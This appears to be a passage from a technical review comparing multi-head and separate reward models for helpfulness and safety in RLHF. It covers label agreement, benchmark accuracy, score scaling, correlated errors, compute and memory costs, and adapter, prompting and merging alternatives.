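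Some of these apparent conflicts are labelling errors. According to *BeaverTails* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. If an annotator is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The agreement rates then imply that $p$ is about 0.749 for helpfulness and 0.734 for harmlessness. Even if the objectives never truly conflicted, one label would be wrong and the other right in

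$$0.749 \times 0.266 + 0.251 \times 0.734 \approx 0.38$$

of pairs, so 38% would look like conflicts. Under the same assumptions, random errors alone can't push the share above 50%, so many of the conflicts in BeaverTails are probably real.

Labelling errors distort measured accuracy on conflicts more when real conflicts are rare. Suppose 10% of pairs truly conflict and each label is right 90% of the time. Real conflicts that the labels also show as conflicts make up 8.2% of all pairs, while pairs that only appear to conflict because one label is wrong make up 16.2%. About two thirds of the apparent conflicts are false, and a perfect safety scorer would match the safety label on only 66% of all apparent conflicts.

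A fair test would therefore need several annotators to recheck the conflict pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF used GPT-4 to assist its annotators and had more consistent labels than BeaverTails, but its crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only 83.8% of the time.

Reward models can disagree more often than labels do. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scored responses from a language model not yet optimised for either objective. Its helpfulness and harmlessness reward models put only 26.0% of response pairs in the same order on HH-RLHF prompts, and 26.1% on BeaverTails prompts. The two models clearly rank responses differently, but without human labels for those responses we can't tell how often both were right. They may also exaggerate the conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only and harmless-only models gave nearly opposite rankings even on harmless prompts, where safety gave no reason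 to prefer a refusal.

### What a direct comparison would need

A researcher running the missing experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF would need to start both designs from the same checkpoint, tune them equally well, and repeat the runs with several random seeds. They would then report how often each design gets both the helpfulness and safety scores right on held-out conflict pairs.

The number of conflict pairs limits how small a difference the test could detect. If the researcher held out a tenth of the 3,552 pairs, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A gap of two or three points between the designs could then easily be due to chance, though comparing them on the same pairs would reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Including conflicts between equally severe responses would enlarge the test set.

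Pragma-VL's data could support a similar test, because every response has both a helpfulness and a harmlessness score. But Wen and colleagues grouped their results by the size of the score gap, not by whether the two scores conflicted.

### Ten safety heads against a single output

The closest published comparison is between a multi-head model and a single-output model. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a reward model with ten heads, each for a safety rule such as avoiding discrimination. They trained it on about 70,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using Llama 3 70B's ratings of each response on each rule.

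They noticed that rules with widely spread ratings were worse at identifying the response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between accuracy and entropy, a measure of spread, was −0.93. ENCORE therefore gives such rules less weight. If $H_k$ is the entropy of the ratings for rule $k$, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

With two rules whose entropies are 0.5 and 1.5, the weights would be 62% and 38%.

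The comparison models have a single output and were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows pairwise accuracy, in per cent, on parts of RewardBench for models that started from the weights of two existing reward models, Skywork and FsfairX. Do Not Answer is a set of prompts that a model should decline.

| Starting model | Reward model | Do Not Answer | Dangerous requests | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | All safety tests |
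|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Single output | 80.8 | 98.0 | 100 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Skywork | Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Skywork | Ten heads, ENCORE weights | 91.9 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |
| FsfairX | Single output | 46.3 | 77.0 | 99.3 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| FsfairX | Ten heads, equal weights | 84.5 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 42.0 | 77.7 |
| FsfairX | Ten heads, ENCORE weights | 90.4 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 83.1 |

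With ENCORE's weights, the ten-head model had the higher overall score from both starting points, Skywork and FsfairX. On harmless XSTest prompts, which model scored higher depended on the starting point. From Skywork, the ten-head model ranked the answer first on 72.4% of the 250 prompts, against 60.0% for the single-output model, a difference of 31 prompts. From FsfairX, the single-output model was ahead by 9.2 points. But that model also favoured an answer far more often on prompts that deserved a refusal, and it ranked fewer than half of the Do Not Answer pairs correctly.

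Accuracy depended heavily on the weights, and also on the starting model. In the FsfairX version, keeping the same ten heads but replacing equal weights with ENCORE's raised accuracy on harmless prompts from 42.0% to 68.8%. A single-output model trained from ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored only 13.6% on those prompts, compared with 60.0% for the one that started from Skywork. Skywork's earlier training had probably led it to usually give higher scores to responses that answer the question.

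These results don't isolate the effect of having several heads, because the ten-head models learned from ratings on ten rules, while the single-output models learned from one preference per pair. All ten heads score aspects of safety, so there was no helpfulness head for them to disagree with. Li and colleagues also didn't test ten separate models, which could learn from the same ratings and use the same weights.

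### Do good judges of helpfulness judge safety badly?

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on a much broader benchmark. Some were reward models trained to output a score, and others were general language models prompted to compare responses. The benchmark has 2,134 prompts from people seeking help and 1,021 red-team prompts, with GPT-4 ratings of the responses. Its results were better than RewardBench's at predicting how well a reward model would choose among a language model's responses, which is another reason for caution about the ENCORE figures.

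Across all 19 models, pairwise accuracy on helpfulness and on harmlessness has a correlation of about +0.70, so models that judge one well usually judge the other well too. Among the ten best models, the rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.57, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off and that a reward model can hardly be competitive at both. However, choosing the models with the best overall scores can create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one objective can reach the top ten only if it is strong on the other.

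Individual models still have different strengths, as these pairwise accuracies show:

| Reward model | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8 | 69.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 78.7 | 66.3 |

A developer who used Eurus for helpfulness and Starling for harmlessness would get 81.8% accuracy on helpfulness and 79.5% on harmlessness. No single trained reward model did as well on both. Only separate models allow this choice. The advantage would probably shrink on new data, because we picked the pair using the test results. Running both models also takes far more computation than running Eurus alone.

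ArmoRM has several heads and Skywork has one output. They are almost equally accurate on helpfulness, but ArmoRM is 9.6 points behind on harmlessness. This comparison is weak evidence about the two designs, because the models learned from different data and few of ArmoRM's ratings concerned safety.

RMB can't measure accuracy on conflict pairs either. Its helpfulness and harmlessness labels apply to different prompts, so no pair has both.

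### Accurate rankings don't settle the final choice

Even if both scores rank a conflict pair correctly, the developer still has to choose between the responses. Suppose a refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and an answer scores 0.9 and 0.5:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with safety doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

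The answer has the higher sum, but doubling the safety scale puts the refusal first. The choice changes when the multiplier exceeds 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. Neither scorer's ranking changes, so pairwise accuracy stays the same.

Real scores can differ in scale by more than this. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* gives an example in which a user asks for a senator's home address. One response supplies an address and scores 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness. The other declines and scores −0.46 and 15.13. The responses differ by 10.09 points on helpfulness and 45.38 on harmlessness, so an equal-weight sum strongly favours the refusal. The response with the address would win only if helpfulness were weighted more than 4.5 times as heavily as harmlessness.

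With Bradley–Terry training, the size of a gap reflects how confidently the model predicts the annotators' choice, so the larger safety gap doesn't show that safety matters more here. If annotators agree more about safety than about helpfulness, safety gaps will tend to be larger, and a plain sum of the scores will give safety more influence. Longer training can also widen the gaps without improving the rankings. Both problems can arise with two heads as easily as with two models.

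Ji and colleagues found that their cost model's fixed zero point fell between human safety grades 3 and 4, where their annotators drew the line between unsafe and safe. A developer can use that zero point to decide whether a response is acceptable, but it doesn't determine how many points of helpfulness should offset one point of cost.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation on a reference set makes the scales comparable, but the result depends on which prompts are in the set. Safety scores vary more on red-team prompts than on cooking questions, so a set full of red-team prompts would reduce the influence of safety.

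Other ways of combining the scores are sensitive to different changes. Multiplying them, as in OpenAI's safe-completions, gives 0.18 for the refusal and 0.45 for the answer. Doubling the safety scale doubles both products and keeps their order, but subtracting 0.4 from both safety scores changes the products to 0.10 and 0.09, so the refusal ranks higher. Llama 2's rule depends on where the safety threshold falls.

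A developer can test the final choice directly with PKU-SafeRLHF, which also has annotators' overall preferences for shared pairs. To check whether the weights are sensible, the developer can measure how often the combined score matches the overall preference on conflict pairs. However, the Safe RLHF experiments found that people agree less about overall preferences than about each attribute separately.

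### Do separate models make independent mistakes?

A second score is most useful when it is right about responses that the first gets wrong. Suppose each scorer overrates 20% of responses. If the errors are independent, both overrate the same response 4% of the time. If the errors coincide completely, that rises to 20%. In general, for error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ whose errors have correlation $\rho$,

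$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, both scorers overrate 12% of responses, three times as many as with independent errors.

Separate weights don't guarantee independent errors. The best evidence comes from ensembles, which combine several reward models trained to score the same thing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained from different random seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and the first kind generalised better than the second. But language models could still exploit some errors that every member made.

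Separate helpfulness and safety models usually resemble the ensembles with shared pretraining. Llama 2's two reward models, for example, started from the same chat checkpoint. Any weakness in that checkpoint, such as failing to recognize a harmful phrase in a language that was rare in its training data, could affect both. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit biases from pretraining, which is consistent with this.

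*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed et al., 2024) found that an ensemble with one shared encoder and several linear heads performed about as well as an ensemble of complete models. The extra encoders therefore seem to have added little useful independence in that setting. However, all the heads had the same objective, so the result doesn't show how correlated the errors of a helpfulness head and a safety head would be.

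Models with different pretraining can also fail in the same categories. Zhou and colleagues found that all the leading models they compared were weak at judging harmlessness in the privacy and intellectual property categories. *ENCORE* tested six general language models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges, and all six were least accurate on Do Not Answer. These results are category averages, so the models may have failed on different pairs, and some of the shared failures may come from doubtful labels.

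A test on PKU-SafeRLHF could settle this for helpfulness and safety by measuring how strongly the two scorers' errors correlate in each design. It should include a pair of separate models built on different pretrained networks. If shared pretraining causes most of the overlap in errors, using different networks should reduce it much more than using two copies of the same one.

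## What does each design cost to train, run and update?

If the backbones are the same size, $K$ separate reward models take about $K$ times as much memory and computation to run as one model with $K$ heads. In most reinforcement learning runs, the difference in total time is much smaller because generating the responses takes longer than scoring them. Separate models can be easier to maintain if one attribute's labels change often.

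### Storage, scoring and training

Suppose the backbone has $N$ weights, each stored in $b$ bytes, and outputs $d$ features. With linear heads, the storage needed is

$$\text{multi-head: } b(N + Kd), \qquad \text{separate: } bK(N + d)$$

Running a transformer takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Scoring $T$ tokens of prompt and response therefore takes about $2NT$ operations with a shared backbone and $2KNT$ with separate ones. These counts omit part of the computation for attention, which matters more for very long texts.

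The table applies these formulas to five attributes and an 8-billion-parameter backbone with 16-bit weights and 4,096 features.

| | One multi-head model | Five separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone weights | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| Linear heads, in total | 41 KB | 41 KB |
| Operations to score 1,000 tokens | 16 trillion | 80 trillion |

The weights of the five separate models would alone fill an 80 GB GPU. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves both memory figures but leaves the ratio the same. More elaborate heads still use little memory. The three transformer heads that Sharma and colleagues attached to a 20-billion-parameter backbone used 300 MB of GPU memory in total.

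Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. How much compute a shared backbone saves depends on the labels. In HelpSteer2, every response has all five ratings, so five separate models would each process the whole dataset. In HH-RLHF, each comparison has one label, so it passes through one backbone under either design and training takes the same amount of compute.

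In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained separate reward and cost models on the same response pairs, starting both from LLaMA-7B and using the same learning rate and number of passes. One model with a shared backbone and two heads would have needed about half the computation.

Training also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for this backbone. A developer who trains the separate models one at a time needs only enough memory for one model.

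Training a reward model usually takes much less compute than using it. The estimates here assume that a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and that each response, with its prompt, has 1,000 tokens. Two training passes through HelpSteer2's 21,362 responses would take about 1.4 hours on one GPU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example of a long reinforcement learning run with 100,000 batches of 512 prompts and eight responses to each prompt. Scoring those roughly 400 million responses would take about 4,550 GPU-hours with the multi-head model and 22,800 with five separate models. A run with 1,000 batches would take a hundredth as many GPU-hours.

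### The other models in a reinforcement learning run

A standard training run holds three models besides the reward model: the policy, which is the language model being trained; the reference model, a frozen copy used to measure how far the policy has drifted; and the value model, which predicts how much reward to expect. The reward and reference models need memory only for their weights, while the policy and value model also need it for gradients and optimiser states (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *HybridFlow*).

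If all four models have 8 billion parameters, the policy and value model take about 128 GB each and the other two take 16 GB each, for a total of 288 GB. Replacing one reward model with five adds 64 GB, or 22%. In algorithms without a value model, the same change raises the total by 40%, from 160 GB to 224 GB. These totals exclude the working memory for generating and processing text.

A second value model would use far more memory than a second reward model. Safe RLHF separately estimates how far each response exceeded expectations on reward and on cost, so it needs value predictions for both. A developer could get these from two value models or from one with two heads. If the developer combines the scores before training the policy, one value model with a single head is enough, even with separate reward models.

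### When scoring takes most of the time

A language model generates one token at a time and must reread its weights from memory for each one. A reward model processes all the tokens of a finished response together, which makes much better use of the GPU. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured GPU utilisation below 40% during generation.

Generation therefore tends to take most of the time in RLHF. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of more than 68.4%. The share is higher for reasoning models, which write long responses. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

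*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of one training step with a 70-billion-parameter model. The step takes 50 to 75 seconds. Generation takes 30 to 45 seconds, and reward scoring takes 5 to 8 seconds, about a tenth of the total.

If one reward model takes a share $s$ of each step, running $K$ models of the same size one after another on the same GPUs multiplies the step's length by $1+(K-1)s$:

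| Share of the step spent on one model's scoring | Two models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 |

For helpfulness and safety alone, a second model might therefore lengthen a typical run by about 10%. With a separate model for each of five attributes, the extra time matters more.

Scoring takes a larger share when the reward model is itself a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, point out that scoring then becomes a full text-generation job. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) used a language model to grade responses on several criteria. Each training step took about 60 seconds for grading, 40 for generating responses and 15 for updating the policy. A lighter grader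 cut grading time to 18 seconds, but the final result was slightly worse.

A reward model much larger than the policy can have a similar effect. Sheng and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which needs more than five times as many operations per token as the policy.

### Total computation and waiting time

Separate models don't depend on each other's scores, so a developer can run them at the same time. Five models on five GPUs take about as long as one model on one GPU, but they still use five times as much computation as a single multi-head model. The developer could instead run a copy of the multi-head model on each of the five GPUs and have each copy score a fifth of the responses. With enough responses to keep every GPU busy, this would take about a fifth of the time.

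Dedicated GPUs also spend time idle. Sheng and colleagues found that on 16 to 64 GPUs, training was fastest when all the models ran one at a time on the same hardware. But with 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, it was fastest to give 64 to the policy, 32 to the value model and 16 each to the reference and reward models. To add four more reward models with 16 GPUs each, the developer would have to add 64 GPUs or take them from the other models.

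Better scheduling can reduce some of the waiting. Yan and colleagues gave one of eight GPUs to the reward model, which started processing each response while the policy was still writing it. This cut the time to reach a given reward with a 7-billion-parameter model from 4,200 to 3,500 minutes, although the reward model still had the same amount of text to process. Zhao and colleagues moved GPUs between generation, scoring and training as the workload changed, which made training 1.50 to 1.95 times as fast as with a fixed group of GPUs for each task. Both methods should reduce the delay from extra reward models, but neither removes the extra computation.

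### Replacing one attribute's scorer

If the safety guidelines change, a developer may need to retrain the safety scorer. With separate models, the helpfulness scores stay the same, so the developer only has to retest the safety model and the rule that combines the scores. With a shared, trainable backbone, retraining can change every score, so the developer has to retest all the heads and may need to reset thresholds like the 0.15 cutoff in Llama 2. Refitting only the safety head avoids this, but the head can then use only the features that the frozen backbone already provides.

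Retraining a shared backbone on new safety data alone could also make it less accurate on the other attributes, so the developer would normally include the data for those attributes again. Suppose each of five attributes has its own dataset of the same size, and the developer trains on all five once and later updates safety four times. Separate models would process 5 + 4 = 9 datasets in total, compared with 5 + 4 × 5 = 25 for the shared model.

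Keeping the other scorers unchanged doesn't guarantee that the language model's other behaviour will stay the same. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained a single-output reward model in eight ways to change how much it rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. Two versions rewarded summaries more and headers less. Language models trained with them wrote such long responses that 48% and 30% hit the length limit, although the edits hadn't targeted length. A developer who replaces one of several separate reward models therefore has to retest the language model on every attribute.

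That test normally requires a new reinforcement learning run, which can take hundreds of GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues found a first check that needs less compute. They scored samples from the current language model with the old and new reward models, then calculated how the change in score varied with each feature of the responses. This correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across six starting models. Forecasts of which of eight edited versions of the reward model would lead to the most reward hacking were accurate for the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. The check can help a developer reject a bad replacement early, but the full test is still necessary.

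### Different schedules, sizes and access rules

With separate models, each attribute can have its own learning rate, number of training passes and final checkpoint. The best checkpoint can be less accurate than others from the same run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used several checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter judge to train language models to write stories. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later one with 82.3%, according to a larger judge. If the best checkpoints for helpfulness and safety come at different times, a shared trainable backbone forces a compromise between them.

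Separate models can also differ in size. Scoring 1,000 tokens with Meta's 70-billion-parameter helpfulness model and its two 8-billion-parameter models takes about 172 trillion operations, only 23% more than the 140 trillion for one shared 70-billion-parameter backbone. Three 70-billion-parameter models would take 420 trillion.

A separate safety model can also make access easier to control. Safety data may include dangerous instructions or private conversations, and a neural network can memorise parts of its training data. If a shared backbone is trained on that data, anyone who receives the weights to score helpfulness also receives weights that may contain some of it. With separate models, a developer can share the helpfulness model freely and restrict the safety model to a small team. The developer could also keep a multi-head model on a restricted server that returns only scores, so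 this advantage matters mainly when other teams need the weights.

### Comparing accuracy on an equal budget

Two 8-billion-parameter models have 16 billion parameters in total. If they are more accurate than one 8-billion-parameter model with two heads, the reason could be that separate models prevent interference between the objectives, or that the pair has more parameters, as in the earlier one-feature example.

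| Comparison with two separate 8-billion-parameter models | What is equal | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| One two-head model with 8 billion parameters | Size of each backbone | Whether a second backbone improves accuracy |
| One two-head model with 16 billion parameters | Total weights and computation per response | Which design makes better use of the budget |

The result of the equal-budget comparison is hard to predict, because larger reward models aren't always more accurate. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of scalar reward models, InternLM2 and Skywork, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat those with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which reason in text before judging, improved steadily from 7 to 32 billion parameters. In *MOSLIM* (2025), a reward model that classifies responses on several attributes also became more accurate as its size increased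 from 7 to 57 to 72 billion parameters.

A reward model's size can affect the language model trained with it, as well as its own accuracy on a fixed test. Raychev and colleagues trained language models with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that answered without reasoning, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the language model, enough to win about 69% of comparisons against the weaker version. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the language model. These results cover only creative writing, and another learned judge provided the ratings. If they hold for scalar reward models, a 16-billion-parameter backbone would be a strong alternative to two smaller ones. Interference might also affect it less, since mixed data hurt larger models less in Anthropic's experiments.

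Four H100 GPUs can hold four copies of the 7-billion-parameter reward model for image editing in *EditScore* (2025), or one copy of the 72-billion-parameter version. Averaging four scores from the small model gave higher accuracy than a single score from the larger models, and the system still processed more images per second. All four scores measured the same thing, however, so the result doesn't show that separate models for different attributes would have the same advantage.

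A fair test must also hold the training data constant. Zhang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter joint model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline trained on the same attribute ratings, but the joint model also learned from ordinary comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that larger reward models generally performed better, but that the gap shrank as the dataset grew. A capacity advantage measured on a small dataset may therefore disappear on a larger one.

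Adding more labels also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scalar reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement available from optimising against a reward model grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would make the improvement only about 25% larger.

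Many model families have no 16-billion-parameter version, but a researcher can run the same test with smaller models. Qwen3 includes models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the researcher could compare two separate 4-billion-parameter models with a two-head model of each size.

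## Can adapters, prompts or merged weights combine the advantages of both?

These methods can combine some of the advantages of both. A developer can give each attribute a small adapter, tell a single model which attribute to score, or train separate models and average their weights. Adapters prevent interference without keeping several backbones in memory, but they usually take as many passes as separate models do. Some of the other designs need only one pass, but the attributes can then interfere with each other. Developers who use a language model as a judge similarly choose between asking for every score in one call and making a separate call for each.

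| Design | What the attributes share | Can one attribute affect another? | Passes for $K$ attributes | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per attribute | Frozen backbone | No | Usually $K$ | None known for reward models |
| Attribute named in a system prompt | All weights | Yes, in training | $K$ | None known |
| Attribute tokens | Backbone and output layer | Yes, in training | 1 | One shared last token |
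| Merged reward models | All weights, after separate training | Yes, in merging | 1 | Mixed training data, for language models only |
| Judge, one call for all criteria | Weights and context | Yes, through the context | 1 | Separate calls |
| Judge, one call per criterion | Weights | No | $K$ | One joint call |

None of these designs appears to have a published test against both a multi-head model and separate models on helpfulness and safety.

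### One adapter per attribute

An adapter leaves the backbone's weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to some of its matrices. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), builds each correction from two thin matrices. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses it to train a group of language models without storing a full copy of each. If $W$ is a frozen matrix, the version for attribute $k$ is

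$$W_k = W + \frac{\alpha}{R} B_k A_k$$

where $R$ is the rank and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B_k$ is $m$ by $R$ and $A_k$ is $R$ by $n$, so the adapter adds $R(m+n)$ parameters. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

If an 8-billion-parameter backbone has adapters on 128 matrices of this size, each attribute adds 16.8 million weights, or 34 MB at 16 bits. Five attributes add 168 MB to the 16 GB backbone, while five separate models need 80 GB. Training an adapter takes about 0.27 GB of memory plus the frozen backbone's 16 GB, compared with 128 GB for training the whole model, because only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser states.

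Separate adapters prevent interference, as separate heads on a frozen backbone do, because each attribute's loss depends only on that attribute's trainable weights. Unlike a linear head, an adapter can change the features. If the information a safety head needs isn't accessible in the frozen backbone's last layer, a safety adapter may be able to recover it from earlier layers.

This flexibility also means that one pass is no longer enough. The first adapted layer receives the same input $h$ for every attribute, so the developer can compute $Wh$ once and add each attribute's correction to it. But the corrections differ, so every later layer receives a different input for each attribute and has to process each one separately.

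A developer can avoid some of this work by adapting only the later layers. If the adapters are in the last fraction $p$ of the network, scoring $K$ attributes takes about

$$(1-p) + Kp = 1 + (K-1)p$$

passes. With five attributes and adapters in the last quarter of the layers, that is two passes instead of five. The price is that each attribute can change less of the computation.

For ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues instead trained one adapter with a single-output head on 95,017 comparisons, froze the adapter and backbone, and then trained the five attribute heads on the resulting features. One forward pass still produces all five scores, but training a head cannot adapt the features to its attribute.

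A developer could combine the two arrangements by training a shared adapter on plentiful comparisons, freezing it, and then training a smaller adapter for each attribute. The attributes would benefit from the shared data in the first stage and couldn't interfere with each other in the second. It is an open question whether this would match the accuracy of separate models. A low-rank correction can't represent every change that full fine-tuning can make, and the stratified-policies paper tests adapters that generate text rather than score it.

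### Telling one model which attribute to score

The reward model for InternLM2, a language model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, was an early alternative to separate models. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), its developers wanted to handle conflicting preferences from different domains without training several preference models. They gave one model a different system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, for each kind of preference. If $s_k$ is the instruction for attribute $k$, the score is

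$$r_k(x,y) = w^\top f_\theta(s_k, x, y)$$

A prompted reward model has one backbone and one head, like a scalar model trained on mixed data, but its input states which standard applies. This removes the "hidden context" that distorts a mixed-data model. Given a refusal and a full answer to a dangerous request, the model can rank the answer first under a helpfulness instruction and the refusal first under a safety instruction.

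Interference is still possible because every attribute trains the same weights, including the head's. Training must also teach the model to use the instruction. If the instruction barely changed the features, the model would behave like an ordinary mixed-data model and rank responses nearly the same way for both attributes.

The amount of computation depends on where the instruction goes. An instruction at the start changes the features of every token after it, so each attribute needs a full pass. An instruction at the end would let the developer process the conversation once and reuse the result. With 1,000 tokens of conversation, five attributes and 20 tokens per instruction, the model would process 1,100 tokens instead of 5,100. If each prompt calls for only one kind of preference, one pass is enough wherever the instruction goes.

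Special tokens can do the same job as instructions. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) uses them in VideoReward, which scores generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and how well they match the text prompt. The input contains one special token for each attribute. A single linear layer turns the features at each token into that attribute's score, so one pass produces all three scores.

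Liu and colleagues wanted to fix what they call context leakage. When a model takes every score from the last token, the same video can get different visual-quality scores with different prompts. They therefore put the visual-quality and motion tokens after the video but before the text prompt, where the prompt can't affect them. The text-alignment token comes after both the video and the prompt.

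They compared this design with an otherwise similar model that took all three scores from the last token. The table shows accuracy on pairs where annotators had a preference.

| Test | One shared last token (%) | Separate tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, overall | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, overall | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, visual quality | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, motion quality | 72.4 | 74.7 |
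| VideoGen-RewardBench, text alignment | 72.1 | 72.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that separate tokens improve performance, but most of the gains were small, and accuracy on visual quality fell slightly. Pairwise accuracy may be the wrong measure of leakage, because both videos in a pair have the same prompt, and anything the prompt adds equally to both scores cancels out. Both versions used one backbone trained on all three attributes, so the experiment doesn't test separate weights.

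Helpfulness and safety both depend on the prompt and the response, so the token for each would have to come after the response. The developer would also need to stop the two tokens from attending to each other. If the backbone were frozen and each attribute had its own trainable token and head, neither objective could affect the other, and one pass would still yield both scores. Developers want this combination, but a single token adds only a few thousand trainable parameters, which may be too few to make up for features the backbone lacks.

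### Averaging separately trained models

Merging turns several trained models into one by averaging their weights. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, write the simplest version as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the full set of weights trained for objective $k$, and $w_k$ is its share of the average. The models need the same architecture and normally start from the same checkpoint. Training costs as much as it does for separate models, but scoring takes one pass.

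If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, merging single-output reward models is nearly the same as averaging their scores. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change from the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the shares add up to 1. Then

$$r\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_k w_k \Delta_k\Big) \approx r(\theta_0) + \sum_k w_k\,\nabla r(\theta_0)^\top \Delta_k \approx \sum_k w_k\, r(\theta_k)$$

Merging two perfectly accurate models with equal weights would give the earlier refusal and full answer about the same combined scores as averaging the models' outputs, 2.5 and 1.5. A developer who only needs the combined reward gets it with half the computation of running both models. But the merged model doesn't give separate scores, and changing the balance between the objectives means merging again. The developer could instead average only the backbones and keep both heads, though each head learned to use its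 own backbone's features and would probably need refitting.

The approximation fails when fine-tuning changes the weights a lot, and useful changes can then cancel. Suppose helpfulness training changes two weights by (+2, +1) and safety training changes them by (−2, +1). The average change is (0, +1), so neither objective keeps its change to the first weight. More elaborate methods try to limit this by keeping only some of each model's changes:

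$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k \odot \Delta_k$$

Here $m_k$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which changes to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Researchers have merged reward models, but for other purposes. Yang and colleagues cite WARM, which averages several reward models trained on the same objective to make the result more robust. *DogeRM* (2024) merges a general reward model with a language model trained on a specialist subject, to give the reward model specialist knowledge without new preference data. Merging in a maths model improved results on RewardBench's maths pairs by 30%, but accuracy fell when the merging weight was large. This suggests that merging can transfer knowledge into a reward model, but it doesn't show that a merged model can keep two conflicting standards apart.

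The evidence on safety comes from language models. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, merged a safety-trained model with a general one and compared the result with a model trained on a mix containing 15% safety data. The merged model reduced harm more, even when the safety model's share was only 0.3, and did better on general tasks at every share tested. Increasing the safety model's share still lowered general performance, so merging improved the trade-off without removing it.

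Yang and colleagues compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their own merging method did 2% to 5% better than data mixing and 1% to 3% better than earlier merging methods. They also found that noise from the preference data built up as they increased the number of merged models from 3 to 12.

These results don't carry over easily to reward models. A language model gives one response to each prompt, and the developer may want that response to balance two objectives, so merging weights can work well. A reward model that scores helpfulness and safety separately has to be able to rank the same two responses in opposite orders, and it fails if merging blends the two rankings into one.

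### Asking a judge for all the scores at once

A language model can also act as a judge without any extra heads. The developer puts the criteria, the prompt and the response into the model's input, and the model writes its verdicts as text. It can assess all the criteria in one call or one criterion per call, using the same weights either way.

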